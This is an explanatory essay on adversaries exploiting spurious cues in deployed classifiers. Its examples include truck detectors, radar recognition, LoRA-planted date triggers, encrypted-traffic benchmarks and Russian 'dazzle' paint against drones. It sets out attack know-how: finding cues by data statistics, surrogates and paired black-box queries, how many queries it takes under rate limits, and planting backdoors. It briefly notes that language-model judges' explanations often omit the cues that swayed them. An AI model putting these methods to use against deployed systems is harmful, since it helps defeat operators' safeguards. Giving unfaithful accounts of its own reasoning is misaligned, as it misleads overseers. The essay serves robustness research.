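# Adversaries who exploit the spurious cues a deployed model relies on

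## Spurious cues and why models rely on them

Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on inputs labelled with the right answers. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels, and engineers then deploy the model on inputs that nobody has labelled. The labels do not show which part of an input makes its answer right.

Suppose an engineer trains a detector to find trucks in aerial photographs. In the training photographs, every truck is on a road, and the photographs without trucks show mostly fields and woods. A road therefore predicts the label "truck" almost as well as a truck does, so a detector that responds mainly to roads will score well in training and on test photographs from the same collection. But it will miss a truck that somebody parks in a field, even if the truck is not camouflaged.

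The road in this example is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not cause or constitute it. The cab, wheels and load bed are *causal features*. If they change enough, the right answer changes, because the photograph no longer shows a truck.

Deployment data nearly always differ from training data in some way. The difference is a *natural shift* if nobody produced it to mislead the model, as when the operator takes the truck detector to a region where drivers park on grass. It is a *chosen shift* if an adversary selects it because the model handles it badly. An *adversary* here is anyone who changes a model's input to get a decision its operator would not want. The term includes an army hiding its supply trucks, but also a haulier who means no harm and parks behind a hedge to avoid an automated roadside charge. Both kinds of shift can produce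 the same photograph of a truck in a field, but the photograph will turn up more often under a chosen shift, because drivers park on grass only now and then, while an adversary who has noticed that the detector misses trucks in fields will park there every time.

Researchers also write of shortcuts, or of Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), recounts that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), sorts cues by origin. Some are world-induced. Trucks spend most of their working lives on roads, so even a perfectly fair sample of photographs would show that pattern. Others are sampling-induced. In the truck example, the trucks are always on roads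 because of the choices of whoever took the pictures. The survey also notes that a feature is spurious only relative to a task, so the road would be relevant to an operator who wants to map traffic.

Researchers have measured the truck problem in synthetic aperture radar, which images the ground in any weather. For more than 25 years, developers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and networks now score about 99% on it. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on MSTAR images with the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image blanked, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A similar control on a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, including trucks, gave 63.3%,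 against 2.5% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the cue in MSTAR to non-random data collection, which made the backgrounds differ from one vehicle class to the next.

Those figures measure how much the background reveals, but a change of scene is better evidence of how much an ordinary network uses it. When Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones, accuracy on full images fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network that received only a square around the vehicle fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. The background therefore lowered the full-image network's accuracy on the new scenes by eight points, but it was not the main cause of the drop.

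Text has such cues too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small language model reached 89.4% accuracy on a standard dataset. The same kind of model, trained on the second sentence alone, still reached 61.6%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Doing the task properly requires both sentences, so the wording of the second must itself help predict the label.

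### Why training favours the cue

Standard training minimises the average error over the training set. If trucks usually appear with roads in the training photographs, a model that uses roads has a lower average error than one that ignores them, and the few photographs where this cue is wrong add little to the average. Jiang and colleagues point out that the average error can stay low even when the error on a small group, such as trucks in fields, is very high.

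A model with two inputs shows the whole mechanism. Let y be +1 if the photograph contains a truck and −1 if it does not. The first input, c, is a reading of the causal feature, and it equals y plus random noise with variance 1. The second, s, is a reading of the cue, and it equals y plus independent noise with variance 0.25. The difference in noise is realistic enough: from high up, a truck is a few blurred pixels and a road is a long clear stripe. The model combines the two readings into a score,

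score = (1 − w)·c + w·s,

with weights that add up to one so that the score is right on average. The error of the score then has variance (1 − w)² + 0.25w². Its derivative with respect to w is −2(1 − w) + 0.5w, which is zero at w = 0.8. The best score is therefore 0.2c + 0.8s. Each reading gets a weight in proportion to one over its variance, 1 for the causal feature and 4 for the cue. (A criterion that allows some bias, or one that works with probabilities, changes the overall scale and keeps the ratio of one to four.)

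This score has an error variance of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the cue alone and 1 for the causal feature alone. Dropping the cue would multiply the error variance by five, so any procedure that minimises average error on these data will use it.

An adversary can lower the same score more easily through the cue than through the causal feature, because a unit change in the cue s moves it by 0.8 and a unit change in the causal feature c moves it by only 0.2. A typical truck on a road has both readings at +1 and a score of 1. If the detector reports a truck whenever the score is above zero, the adversary can evade it by lowering either c by 5 or s by 1.25. Lowering c by 5 would take it far below the reading of an ordinary empty field, but moving the truck to a place that looks as roadless as the average truck-free photograph lowers s to −1 and the score to −0.6. The cue is usually also easier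 and less expensive to change, because the adversary still needs a usable truck.

With the same numbers, a sensible operator keeps the cue because it still helps when it becomes much less reliable. Suppose that in deployment roads become a much poorer guide, and the variance of the noise in s quadruples to 1. The old weights then give an error variance of 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, which is still lower than the 1 from using the causal feature alone. The variance of the cue's noise has to exceed six times its training level before the operator would do better without the cue. A mild natural shift produces roughly this kind of random noise, whereas an adversary pushes s in one direction, on exactly the photographs he cares about.

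In this model the label produces both readings and neither one causes it, so a purist will object to calling c causal and s spurious. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) avoids the word "spurious" because a feature caused by the label is genuinely correlated with it. The wider definition above deliberately includes such features, because an adversary may still be able to manipulate them. For example, tyre tracks are caused by a truck and are real evidence of one, but an adversary can rake them away while the truck remains.

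The arithmetic does not depend on this. In another version of the example, the causal feature x₁ comes first, the label is x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and the cue x₂ is the label plus noise of variance σ². This version goes back to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) writes it out in symbols. The best predictor is (σ²x₁ + x₂)/(σ² + 1), so at σ² = 0.25 the weights are again 0.2 and 0.8. These weights depend on σ², which changes from place to place. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the correlation spurious because of that instability. A predictor that has to hold up for any value of σ² puts all its weight on x₁.

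The linear model weights each cue by its precision alone, but neural networks can favour a cue because it is easy to compute. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier controlled experiments in which networks, especially deeper ones, relied on simple features even when harder ones predicted the label better. This is usually called simplicity bias. A network could therefore rely on the road rather than the truck, even where the truck is the better predictor, because a stripe of uniform grey is simpler than a shape.

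The strength of the simplicity bias depends on the data and the training method. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, which counts both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained in the data. A simple shortcut takes few bits to state. A complex feature shortens the total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than the longer rule adds. More data can therefore lead a network to drop a simple cue, but for the same reason it can also lead a network to adopt a complicated one.

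The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, also affects how much the model relies on a spurious cue. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the cue is an extra pixel in pictures of handwritten digits. When the pixel was faint, ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at more even rates. Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough.

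Counterexamples in the training data weaken a model's reliance on a spurious cue, and accuracy can fall sharply without them. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used a standard set of bird pictures with land or water behind the bird. When they left out the 240 of 4,795 training images in which the bird and background did not match, accuracy on the bird-background combination the model handled worst fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. The truck detector's training data also lacks counterexamples, since it contains no trucks off the road.

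### How little it takes

A spurious cue can be far smaller than the one in the linear example, which was present in every input. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further for a narrow job, provides a demonstration. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires by freezing the original weights and training only some small added matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted one date, such as 2014-09-25, at a random place in every training text of one class and fine-tuned a model with a rank of 64. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts, from both classes. The base model had divided the test set 14,003 to 10,997. The model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 texts to class 0, and the model trained with dates in class 1 assigned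 24,488 to class 1.

One date is a very small cue in a whole text, but every training text of one class had a date, and the experimenters put none in the other. In the terms of the linear example, the date is a reading with almost no noise, so it should get nearly all the weight. Ordinary text seldom contains such a reliable cue. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked their four datasets before inserting anything and found few or no words that predicted the label by themselves. They worry about leftover markup, templates and metadata, which can predict the label by accident.

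They also ran weaker versions of the experiment. When only half the texts of the class had marks, but the marks made up a tenth of each marked text's length, accuracy was 7 to 20 points higher on marked test data than on clean test data for a model with 22 million parameters, depending on the rank. For Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, the gap on film reviews was under one point at every rank. This small gap may not mean that the model is nearly immune to the marks. The gap measures how much the marks help when they point to the right class, as they did in training, whereas an adversary would put them on the wrong class. A model that already classifies most reviews correctly has few errors for a mark to fix, so its gap will be small however heavily it relies on the marks. Size offers no clear protection, since a model with 24 billion parameters showed a gap of 12 points.

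The paper's claim that longer fine-tuning does not help is stronger than its own results support. In the smallest model, at rank 1, the gap shrank from 20 points after 500 training steps to 5 after 30,000.

A spurious cue can also be rare in the training data. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied such cues in image classifiers in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They were motivated partly by a 2020 case in which a training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier gave every picture with a pink background a higher probability of being Tony Blair.

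The researchers chose a target class, added a fixed pattern to a few of its training images, trained the network, and then added the same pattern to test images. The patterns included a small square in a corner and random noise over the whole picture. They measured the share of test images whose predicted probability for the target class rose by more than a tenth when the pattern was added. On three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images, and over five training runs each, the strongest noise pattern raised this share significantly when one to three training images had been marked with it. Small squares had less effect. Accuracy on unmarked test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the effect.

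Photographs with natural contexts gave a more mixed result. Yang and colleagues removed all pictures with one context, such as autumn scenery, from the training set, then put back ten that showed a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other things in the same context for that object.

Their analysis of a linear model explains why the effect appears so quickly. The model's reliance on the mark jumps as soon as the share of marked examples rises above zero, provided the mark is strong compared with the noise in the part of the input where it appears. Rarity matters little if the mark is never wrong when it appears and nothing else varies in that corner of the picture. This is inverse-variance weighting again, and it limits the claim that a little correlation is enough. A cue can be tiny and rare, but in these experiments it was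 always reliable when it occurred. If the cue in the truck example had a noise variance of 25 instead of 0.25, its weight would fall from 80% to about 4%.

In the third case, the cues arose without anyone planting them. Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, so software that sorts it, for instance into malware families or mobile apps, has to work from packet headers and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 19 public datasets in *Bias in the Shadows*. They ranked every header field by how much knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the label, corrected for chance agreement, and then judged by hand which of the top fields were legitimate predictors.

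The suspected spurious cues fell into three groups. Addresses, ports and server names often reveal the label directly, because the people who built the dataset used them to assign it. The leading digits of timestamps and sequence numbers stay constant within a session, so they identify it. Fields such as the TCP window size, the amount of data a machine will accept at once, reflect the state of the network. For the same apps, the distribution of window sizes changed sharply between a fast, stable connection and a slow one that dropped packets.

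Wang and colleagues then hid fields from two classifiers on six of the datasets. Setting addresses and ports to zero lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained traffic model, from 0.39 to 0.29 on ten families of ransomware and from 0.88 to 0.83 on one set of VPN traffic. On the other four datasets, accuracy fell by less than 0.03. On a second VPN set, hiding the sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered accuracy much more, from 0.96 to 0.86. Hiding some fields didn't lower accuracy, and hiding a few of them improved it slightly.

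The study does not test weak correlations, because its ranking selected strong ones. A small loss also does not rule a field out as a cue, since several fields may carry the same information. The study does show that public benchmarks contain such cues even when nobody has planted them. These cues are convenient for an adversary because the sender of the traffic sets many of the fields. Malware can use a different port or server name and do the same harm, and Wang and colleagues call the server name a fragile signal for malware because malware authors change it to evade detection.

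### Cues, pixel noise and planted backdoors

The best-known way to fool an image classifier is to change many pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's answer flips. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describe such attacks as techniques that analyse the parameters of a neural network. The attacker computes the change against a particular model or a stand-in for it. This is the main practical difference from exploiting a spurious cue, which comes from the data. Someone who has seen the training photographs, or only their statistics, can guess that roads matter without running any model, and can explain the trick to a driver in one sentence.

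The type of vehicle and its orientation, position and scale can also weaken an attack that uses computed noise. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) set out to measure how much these factors matter in tests on a detector of military and civilian vehicles. A spurious cue such as an off-road setting, by contrast, is present whatever angle the vehicle is seen from.

The two methods sometimes overlap. One of the patterns that Yang and colleagues attached to a class was faint random noise, which their networks learned as a cue. Their strongest noise pattern also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it. The errors a pattern causes may therefore come partly from a correlation in the data and partly from the disturbance to the image. To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a network trained without the pattern. An attacker can also combine the methods, for example by using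 a model's parameters to design a large, visible sticker.

A backdoor is a cue that an attacker plants. He adds marked examples to the training data under the label he wants, and after someone trains a model on them, he shows it the mark to get that label. He therefore needs a way to alter the data before training, which the owner of the truck in the field does not. The inserted dates and the corner squares above were planted the same way, so they are small backdoors. They are still evidence about ordinary cues, because training doesn't distinguish a planted correlation from one that was already there. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that people examining the data can't tell the two apart either, unless they assume something about what natural data look like. Its example is a tennis ball, which acts as a trigger in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. No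 attacker put it there, and an adversary could use it at test time without altering the training set.

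## How an adversary finds out which cues a model uses

An adversary can exploit a cue like the tennis ball only once he knows it works. How he learns this depends on his access. He may have the training data, or a model that resembles the target. He may be able to send inputs to the target and see its answers, or read the reasons its operator gives for them. Some adversaries have none of this and can only try something and see what happens.

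### Statistics of the training data

Anyone who has the aerial photographs from the truck example can count how often roads appear with and without trucks, and the operator has no chance to notice.

*Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) describes a search of this kind on ImageNet. The search used the statistics of the images in each class to find patterns strongly linked to particular labels. Each pattern is a direction, a change that an adversary can make to many different images. In the truck example, the simplest direction would be the average photograph with a truck minus the average photograph without one. It would be greyish because of the roads, and adding it to a photograph of a field would make the field slightly more road-coloured. The search did not use the victim model or a surrogate (a stand-in that the adversary can study freely), whereas earlier researchers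 had generally found such directions by optimising against one or the other.

A search this wide turns up chance correlations. Testing 100 patterns against each of 1,000 classes means 100,000 comparisons, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about 5,000 of them would look like real links even if there were none. Mandal and colleagues therefore used statistical controls to remove random correlations from their candidates. A common control is to shuffle the labels and keep only patterns that are linked more strongly to the real labels than any pattern is to the shuffled ones.

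The remaining patterns changed models' predictions directly and predictably, with more targeted effects than generic image corruption. They also worked across convolutional networks and transformers, two quite different designs. Mandal and colleagues conclude that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset and not from one model's peculiarities. The effect may be modest, though. According to a machine-written summary posted with a copy of the paper, the patterns produced more false positives for the target label and raised its rank, sometimes into the top few, but did not consistently make it the top prediction. If that is right, the patterns would be more useful against a system that raises an alarm for any label in its top five than against one that acts only on the first.

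In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from 20 kinds of planted backdoor in the literature and found natural counterparts of most of them in models that nobody had tampered with.

An adversary can learn from the training data which cues are available, but not how much a given model uses them. In Shaya's radar experiments, the background alone was usually enough to identify the vehicle, yet it was not the main cause of an ordinary network's errors on new scenes. The operator may also have trained the model on private data. A direction in which to change the image helps only someone who can edit the digital file, which the owner of the truck usually can't do.

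### A surrogate model

An adversary can use a surrogate to learn which cues a trained model really uses, because he can inspect its internals and run as many trials as he likes without the operator knowing. The attack works only if the weakness he finds transfers, meaning that the target has it too.

Most research on transfer concerns computed pixel noise, which transfers unevenly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed noise for 1,000 images on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. With one common method, the noise fooled ResNet-50 99.9% of the time, another convolutional network 57.9% of the time and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. A stronger method fooled the transformer 46.3% of the time. These rates count any wrong answer as a success. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, by Springer, Mitchell and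 Kenyon, notes that noise designed to produce one chosen wrong answer tends to transfer less well between architectures.

The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attack transfers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test, which uses a single undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, can overestimate transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that noise from adversarially trained surrogates, which have learned from images altered to fool them, transfers better than noise from ordinary models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer in a sample from 68 defended models. These last two results are compatible because the second study compared defended models only with one another. Transfer may improve when the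 surrogate is somewhat robust but not improve further as its robustness increases.

Spurious cues ought to transfer between models more readily than noise, since models trained on the same data are exposed to the same correlations. The best evidence comes from Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They split an adversarially trained ResNet-50's evidence for each ImageNet class into components, each capturing one way the training images of that class vary. For each component, they started with a plain grey image and changed it to increase that component. A component for the hummingbird class, for example, was suspect if the resulting image showed a bird feeder but no hummingbird. A researcher spent about 45 seconds per class looking at ten components, so all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious cues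 in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that showed a cue without the object. For example, classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds. For 100 of the cues, they measured how often a classifier assigned the class a higher probability in a genuine picture of it than in a cue-only picture. A classifier that ignored the cue would score 1. The surrogate scored 0.630, and three larger models trained on the same data scored between 0.803 and 0.882. Models pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet reached about 0.9, so more data reduced reliance on the cues but did not eliminate it.

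These scores exaggerate how well a typical picture of a bird feeder fools a classifier, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers got it wrong. Models outside those four were also affected, so the selection doesn't account for the transfer. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) had found something similar without looking for particular cues. Unaltered photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong also fooled classifiers with other architectures.

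Language models make many of the same mistakes, which should help an adversary who studies a surrogate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of such cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But a shared error need not come from a shared spurious cue, because a very plausible wrong option could mislead models that have little in common.

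### Cues that a person can describe

Most adversaries can make more use of a cue that is a recognizable object, such as a bird feeder, than of a direction in pixel space, because they can buy the object. Researchers have looked for such cues with copy-and-paste tests, in which they paste one natural image into another and see whether the classifier changes its answer. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), a person had to study synthetic patterns, decide which real objects they resembled and test those objects.

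*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a way to automate the search. To find images that make a network classify envelopes as cartons, for example, the method first generates ten synthetic patches that have this effect. It then compares the network's internal response to these patches with its response to 265,457 natural images and picks the 300 most similar, leaving out any that the network already rates as likely to be cartons. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of envelopes and keeps the ten that most effectively cause the error. In this case, the ten were pictures of cats. The follow-up, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), gives another example, in which adding a cat makes the network classify a photocopier as a printer.

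Casper and colleagues ran this search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it produced, 6.9% caused the intended error at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of control patches, which came from pictures of the target class itself. For 963 of the 5,000 pairs, the best patch worked at least half the time. When the search used unlike classes, trying to turn clothing into traffic objects such as fire engines, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often. An adversary therefore has much better prospects of getting an envelope classified as a carton than a coat classified as a fire engine.

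The method needs the network's internals, so an adversary would have to run it on a surrogate. Casper and colleagues tested their patches only on the network they had searched, so their tests don't show how often the patches would work on other networks. Some of their findings, such as the network mistaking a tandem for a tricycle when young children are present, look like biases in the data and could well transfer. Others, such as mistaking black and white birds for killer whales, may depend more on how one network represents images.

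*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) addresses transfer by studying CLIP, a public model that turns text and images into lists of numbers. Many image generators use CLIP to process their prompts. The paper's system, MultiMon, searched collections of sentences for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but another language model rates as different in meaning, such as descriptions of a table with a few cups and a table with many cups. MultiMon then prompted GPT-4 to find general patterns in 150 such pairs. GPT-4 identified 14, including negation and quantity, and generated new pairs for each.

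On these new pairs, five image generators made errors 80.0% of the time, compared with 20.5% on pairs from a baseline system. Without the scraped examples, language models named only two of the 14 patterns. Strictly, MultiMon finds the opposite of a spurious cue, a change in meaning to which the model hardly responds. An adversary can use that too, by changing an input's meaning in a way that the model does not detect.

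### Comparing inputs that differ in one feature

An adversary with black-box access can test a suspected cue on the target itself by submitting two inputs that differ only in that feature and checking whether the answer changes. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) made this comparison by hiding the people in photographs. One classifier's prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time.

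The adversary still needs a list of candidate cues, which a language model can now write. In *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 proposed 32 things that often appear near a given object, then filtered the list. An object detector sorted a large set of photographs by whether they contained each thing, and the researchers asked several multimodal models, which take both images and text, whether the object was there. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in one collection of everyday photographs 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. In photographs without the object, it reported the object 11.2% of the time with the cue and 1.4% without it. A newer model, Qwen3.5, did better on the same photographs, but its recognition rate still fell from 96.9% to 86.4% when the cue was absent.

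These gaps make the method look somewhat better than it is. For each object, Hosseini and colleagues report the largest gap among all the candidates, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. They also compared different photographs, so those without the cue may have been harder in other ways. However, a check against random rankings indicates that chance alone doesn't explain the gaps.

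A list written by a language model will also miss cues that nobody would think of. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, 2025) found that camera settings and image processing leave traces in many models' representations, and that these traces can overshadow what the picture shows.

Newer systems revise their own hypotheses about a model's weaknesses. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) gave an automated loop an initial list of hypothesized weaknesses in a small vision-language model. The loop rewrote every hypothesis and found new kinds of failure, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which studies AI agents, starts from an observed failure, hypothesizes a cause and writes new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context. A paired comparison instead changes only the suspected cause.

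### How many pairs it takes

Suppose that adding a cue changes 20% of a model's decisions, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. An adversary can test pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the cue is present, and a single changed decision shows that the cue matters. The chance of seeing no change in n independent pairs is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 14, so 14 pairs, or 28 queries, give at least a 95% chance of finding the cue. A cue that changes 5% of decisions would take 59 pairs, and one as strong as the people next to the tennis racket would take four.

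Real comparisons are noisier. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and editing a photograph can leave marks that affect the answer. Suppose that an irrelevant edit changes 5% of decisions, and that the adversary knows this. If he runs 27 pairs and accepts a feature as a cue when at least four decisions change, he will wrongly accept an irrelevant feature 4% of the time and detect the 20% cue 82% of the time. Twenty-seven is the smallest number of pairs that keeps false alarms below 5% and detection above 80%.

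The adversary also usually has more than one candidate cue to test. With 32 candidates, that rule would accept one or two irrelevant features on average. To keep the chance of accepting any irrelevant feature below 5%, and still have about an 80% chance of detecting the real cue, he needs 55 pairs per candidate and a threshold of nine changes. If he reuses the same 55 unaltered inputs for every candidate, he needs 55 + 32 × 55 = 1,815 queries. Hosseini and colleagues used more because they wanted to measure the size of each effect. In their smaller set-up, they asked three questions about each of 100 photographs, for a total of 300 answers per candidate and up to 9,600 per object.

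A limit of 100 queries an hour hardly slows this adversary, who can test one suspected cue in about half an hour and all 32 in 18 hours. At ten queries a day, one cue takes six days and all 32 take half a year. Rate limits therefore work much better against an adversary who has no idea what to look for than against one who has already narrowed the list with public data or a surrogate. They also work less well if the adversary can open several accounts.

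Slow decisions matter little if the adversary can submit everything at once. If each decision takes a month and he has to wait for it before submitting again, 27 pairs take four and a half years.

The adversary needs more pairs when some feedback is hidden or wrong. If he learns the outcome of only half his submissions, at random, he sees both outcomes in a pair only a quarter of the time and needs 108 pairs instead of 27. If he instead sees every outcome but misreads 10% of them, then even for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, pairs with no real change appear to change 18% of the time, and pairs that test the cue appear to change 31% of the time. He needs roughly 64 pairs to distinguish these two rates, compared with 14 when he reads every outcome correctly.

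### Explanations of decisions

An operator who explains decisions can save the adversary much of this search. If a rejected applicant learns that his address counted against him, he has one possible cue to test instead of 32.

However, explanations don't separate spurious cues from causal features. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, ranked words by attention score, a measure of how much weight a language model gives each word. None of the top ten words for film reviews was a spurious cue. They included "terrific" and "impeccable", which are good evidence of a favourable review. The researchers needed two more steps to find spurious cues. First they looked for words that mattered in one dataset but not in another, as "Spielberg" might in reviews of films but not of restaurants. Then they replaced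 each remaining word with one of similar meaning. In one product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" changed the model's prediction from negative to positive.

An adversary can often skip those steps because he knows his own case. The applicant knows whether he can change his address on paper without moving, and he doesn't need a second dataset to know that this wouldn't change his ability to repay.

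The explanation may be wrong, though. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated attention scores to deceive the people who relied on them. When language models are used as judges, their explanations often omit the cues that influenced their verdicts. Even a correct explanation may name a feature without its weight or threshold, so the applicant learns only part of the rule.

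### Trial and error in the field

The haulier who wants to avoid the roadside charge may not have a theory of how the detector works. He tries different parking places and keeps using the ones where he isn't billed, much as a player learns by practice to beat an opponent whose strategy never changes.

Laboratory searches show that trial and error can work when feedback is quick. Madan (2025) tested classifiers trained with half a million images, using an evolution strategy. This procedure tries random variations, keeps the better ones and varies them again. Moving the camera produced an error in over 71% of cases, and changing the lighting did so in 42%. The training images had covered camera positions and lighting without bias, so an adversary would not have found these failures by studying statistics of the data. Trial and error can also find weaknesses unrelated to spurious cues.

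Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained one model to ask another questions about 1,000 photographs. The questioner was rewarded for each valid question the other model got wrong, and rewarded more if the question differed from its earlier successes. It needed nothing from the other model except its answers, but it did need a third model to mark every attempt. In one set-up, the other model got 32% of the valid questions wrong before the questioner had any training. As training went on, the questioner asked about finer visual details and new combinations of skills, which exposed further kinds of failure.

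The haulier has far fewer attempts, and he can easily learn something false. Suppose the detector misses 30% of trucks whatever their drivers do, and 1,000 drivers each adopt a useless trick. About 300 of them will escape the charge the first time, and about 27 will escape it three times in a row and probably conclude that the trick works. To test it, a driver would also have to park without the trick and risk the charge. An army has a harder problem. Its truck may survive the day because the detector missed it, because no aircraft came over, or because the enemy commander saved his missile for something else.

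Drivers who share their results can judge much more reliably whether a trick works. If ten of them try the same trick and nine escape, luck is a poor explanation, since with a useless trick at least nine would escape in only about one of every 7,000 groups of ten.

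## Changing appearance and surroundings to mislead vision systems

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on heavy Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight, zebra-like stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. In both, white paint covers much of the dark green truck, including the wheels and tyres.

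Ukraine was then stepping up its drone strikes on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, and some of its drones use AI to find targets. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the US-made Hornet, which costs about $6,000, flies into an object that an operator selects and that software may have flagged. Several pro-Russian bloggers wrote that the stripes were meant to confuse such drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

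In an attack of this kind, software first searches a road for vehicles, then a person approves a target and the drone steers towards it. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant for the search, while one of the bloggers pointed to the final approach. The search is the better guess, because on its final approach the drone only has to track an object that somebody has already picked out, and high-contrast stripes may even make that easier. The paint doesn't help against the person either, since anyone who looks at the picture will see a truck with stripes. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative for battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike.

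Once the stripes fail to fool a drone, they can put the driver in more danger. Military and civilian vehicles share these roads, so a plain truck could be either, but zebra stripes clearly mark a KAMAZ as military. Newdick points out that developers could also train a drone to detect the pattern.

The paint would have little effect on a thermal camera's image, because the camera detects heat from the engine and bodywork rather than reflected light. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, says that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both thermal and visible-light cameras, and that the stripes would give very little protection if the drones detect targets mainly with the thermal ones. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that the paint might reduce the truck's heat signature, or that the army might combine it with thermal camouflage.

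The stripes could interfere with detection by an ordinary camera in several ways. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that forest green paint and the letter Z, which Russian forces put on their vehicles, would be obvious inputs to a detector. Both are spurious cues because a truck can carry the same shells whatever its paint. The stripes also break up the outline of the cab and load bed, making these causal features harder to recognize. A detector's developers are also unlikely to have had pictures of striped trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images in the training data.

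Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because Ukrainian developers would retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians would then change the pattern. The swirls may already be such a change. Developers can add stripes to computer models of trucks and train on those instead of waiting for thousands of photographs. But Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with endless new patterns. Marijan also warns that a detector trained too much on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian van.

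No one has published a measurement of the paint's effect on hit rates. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), a Ukrainian regimental commander says the paint will not stop his drones from burning the trucks. He gives no figures, and he would have reason to say this whether or not it was true. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms.

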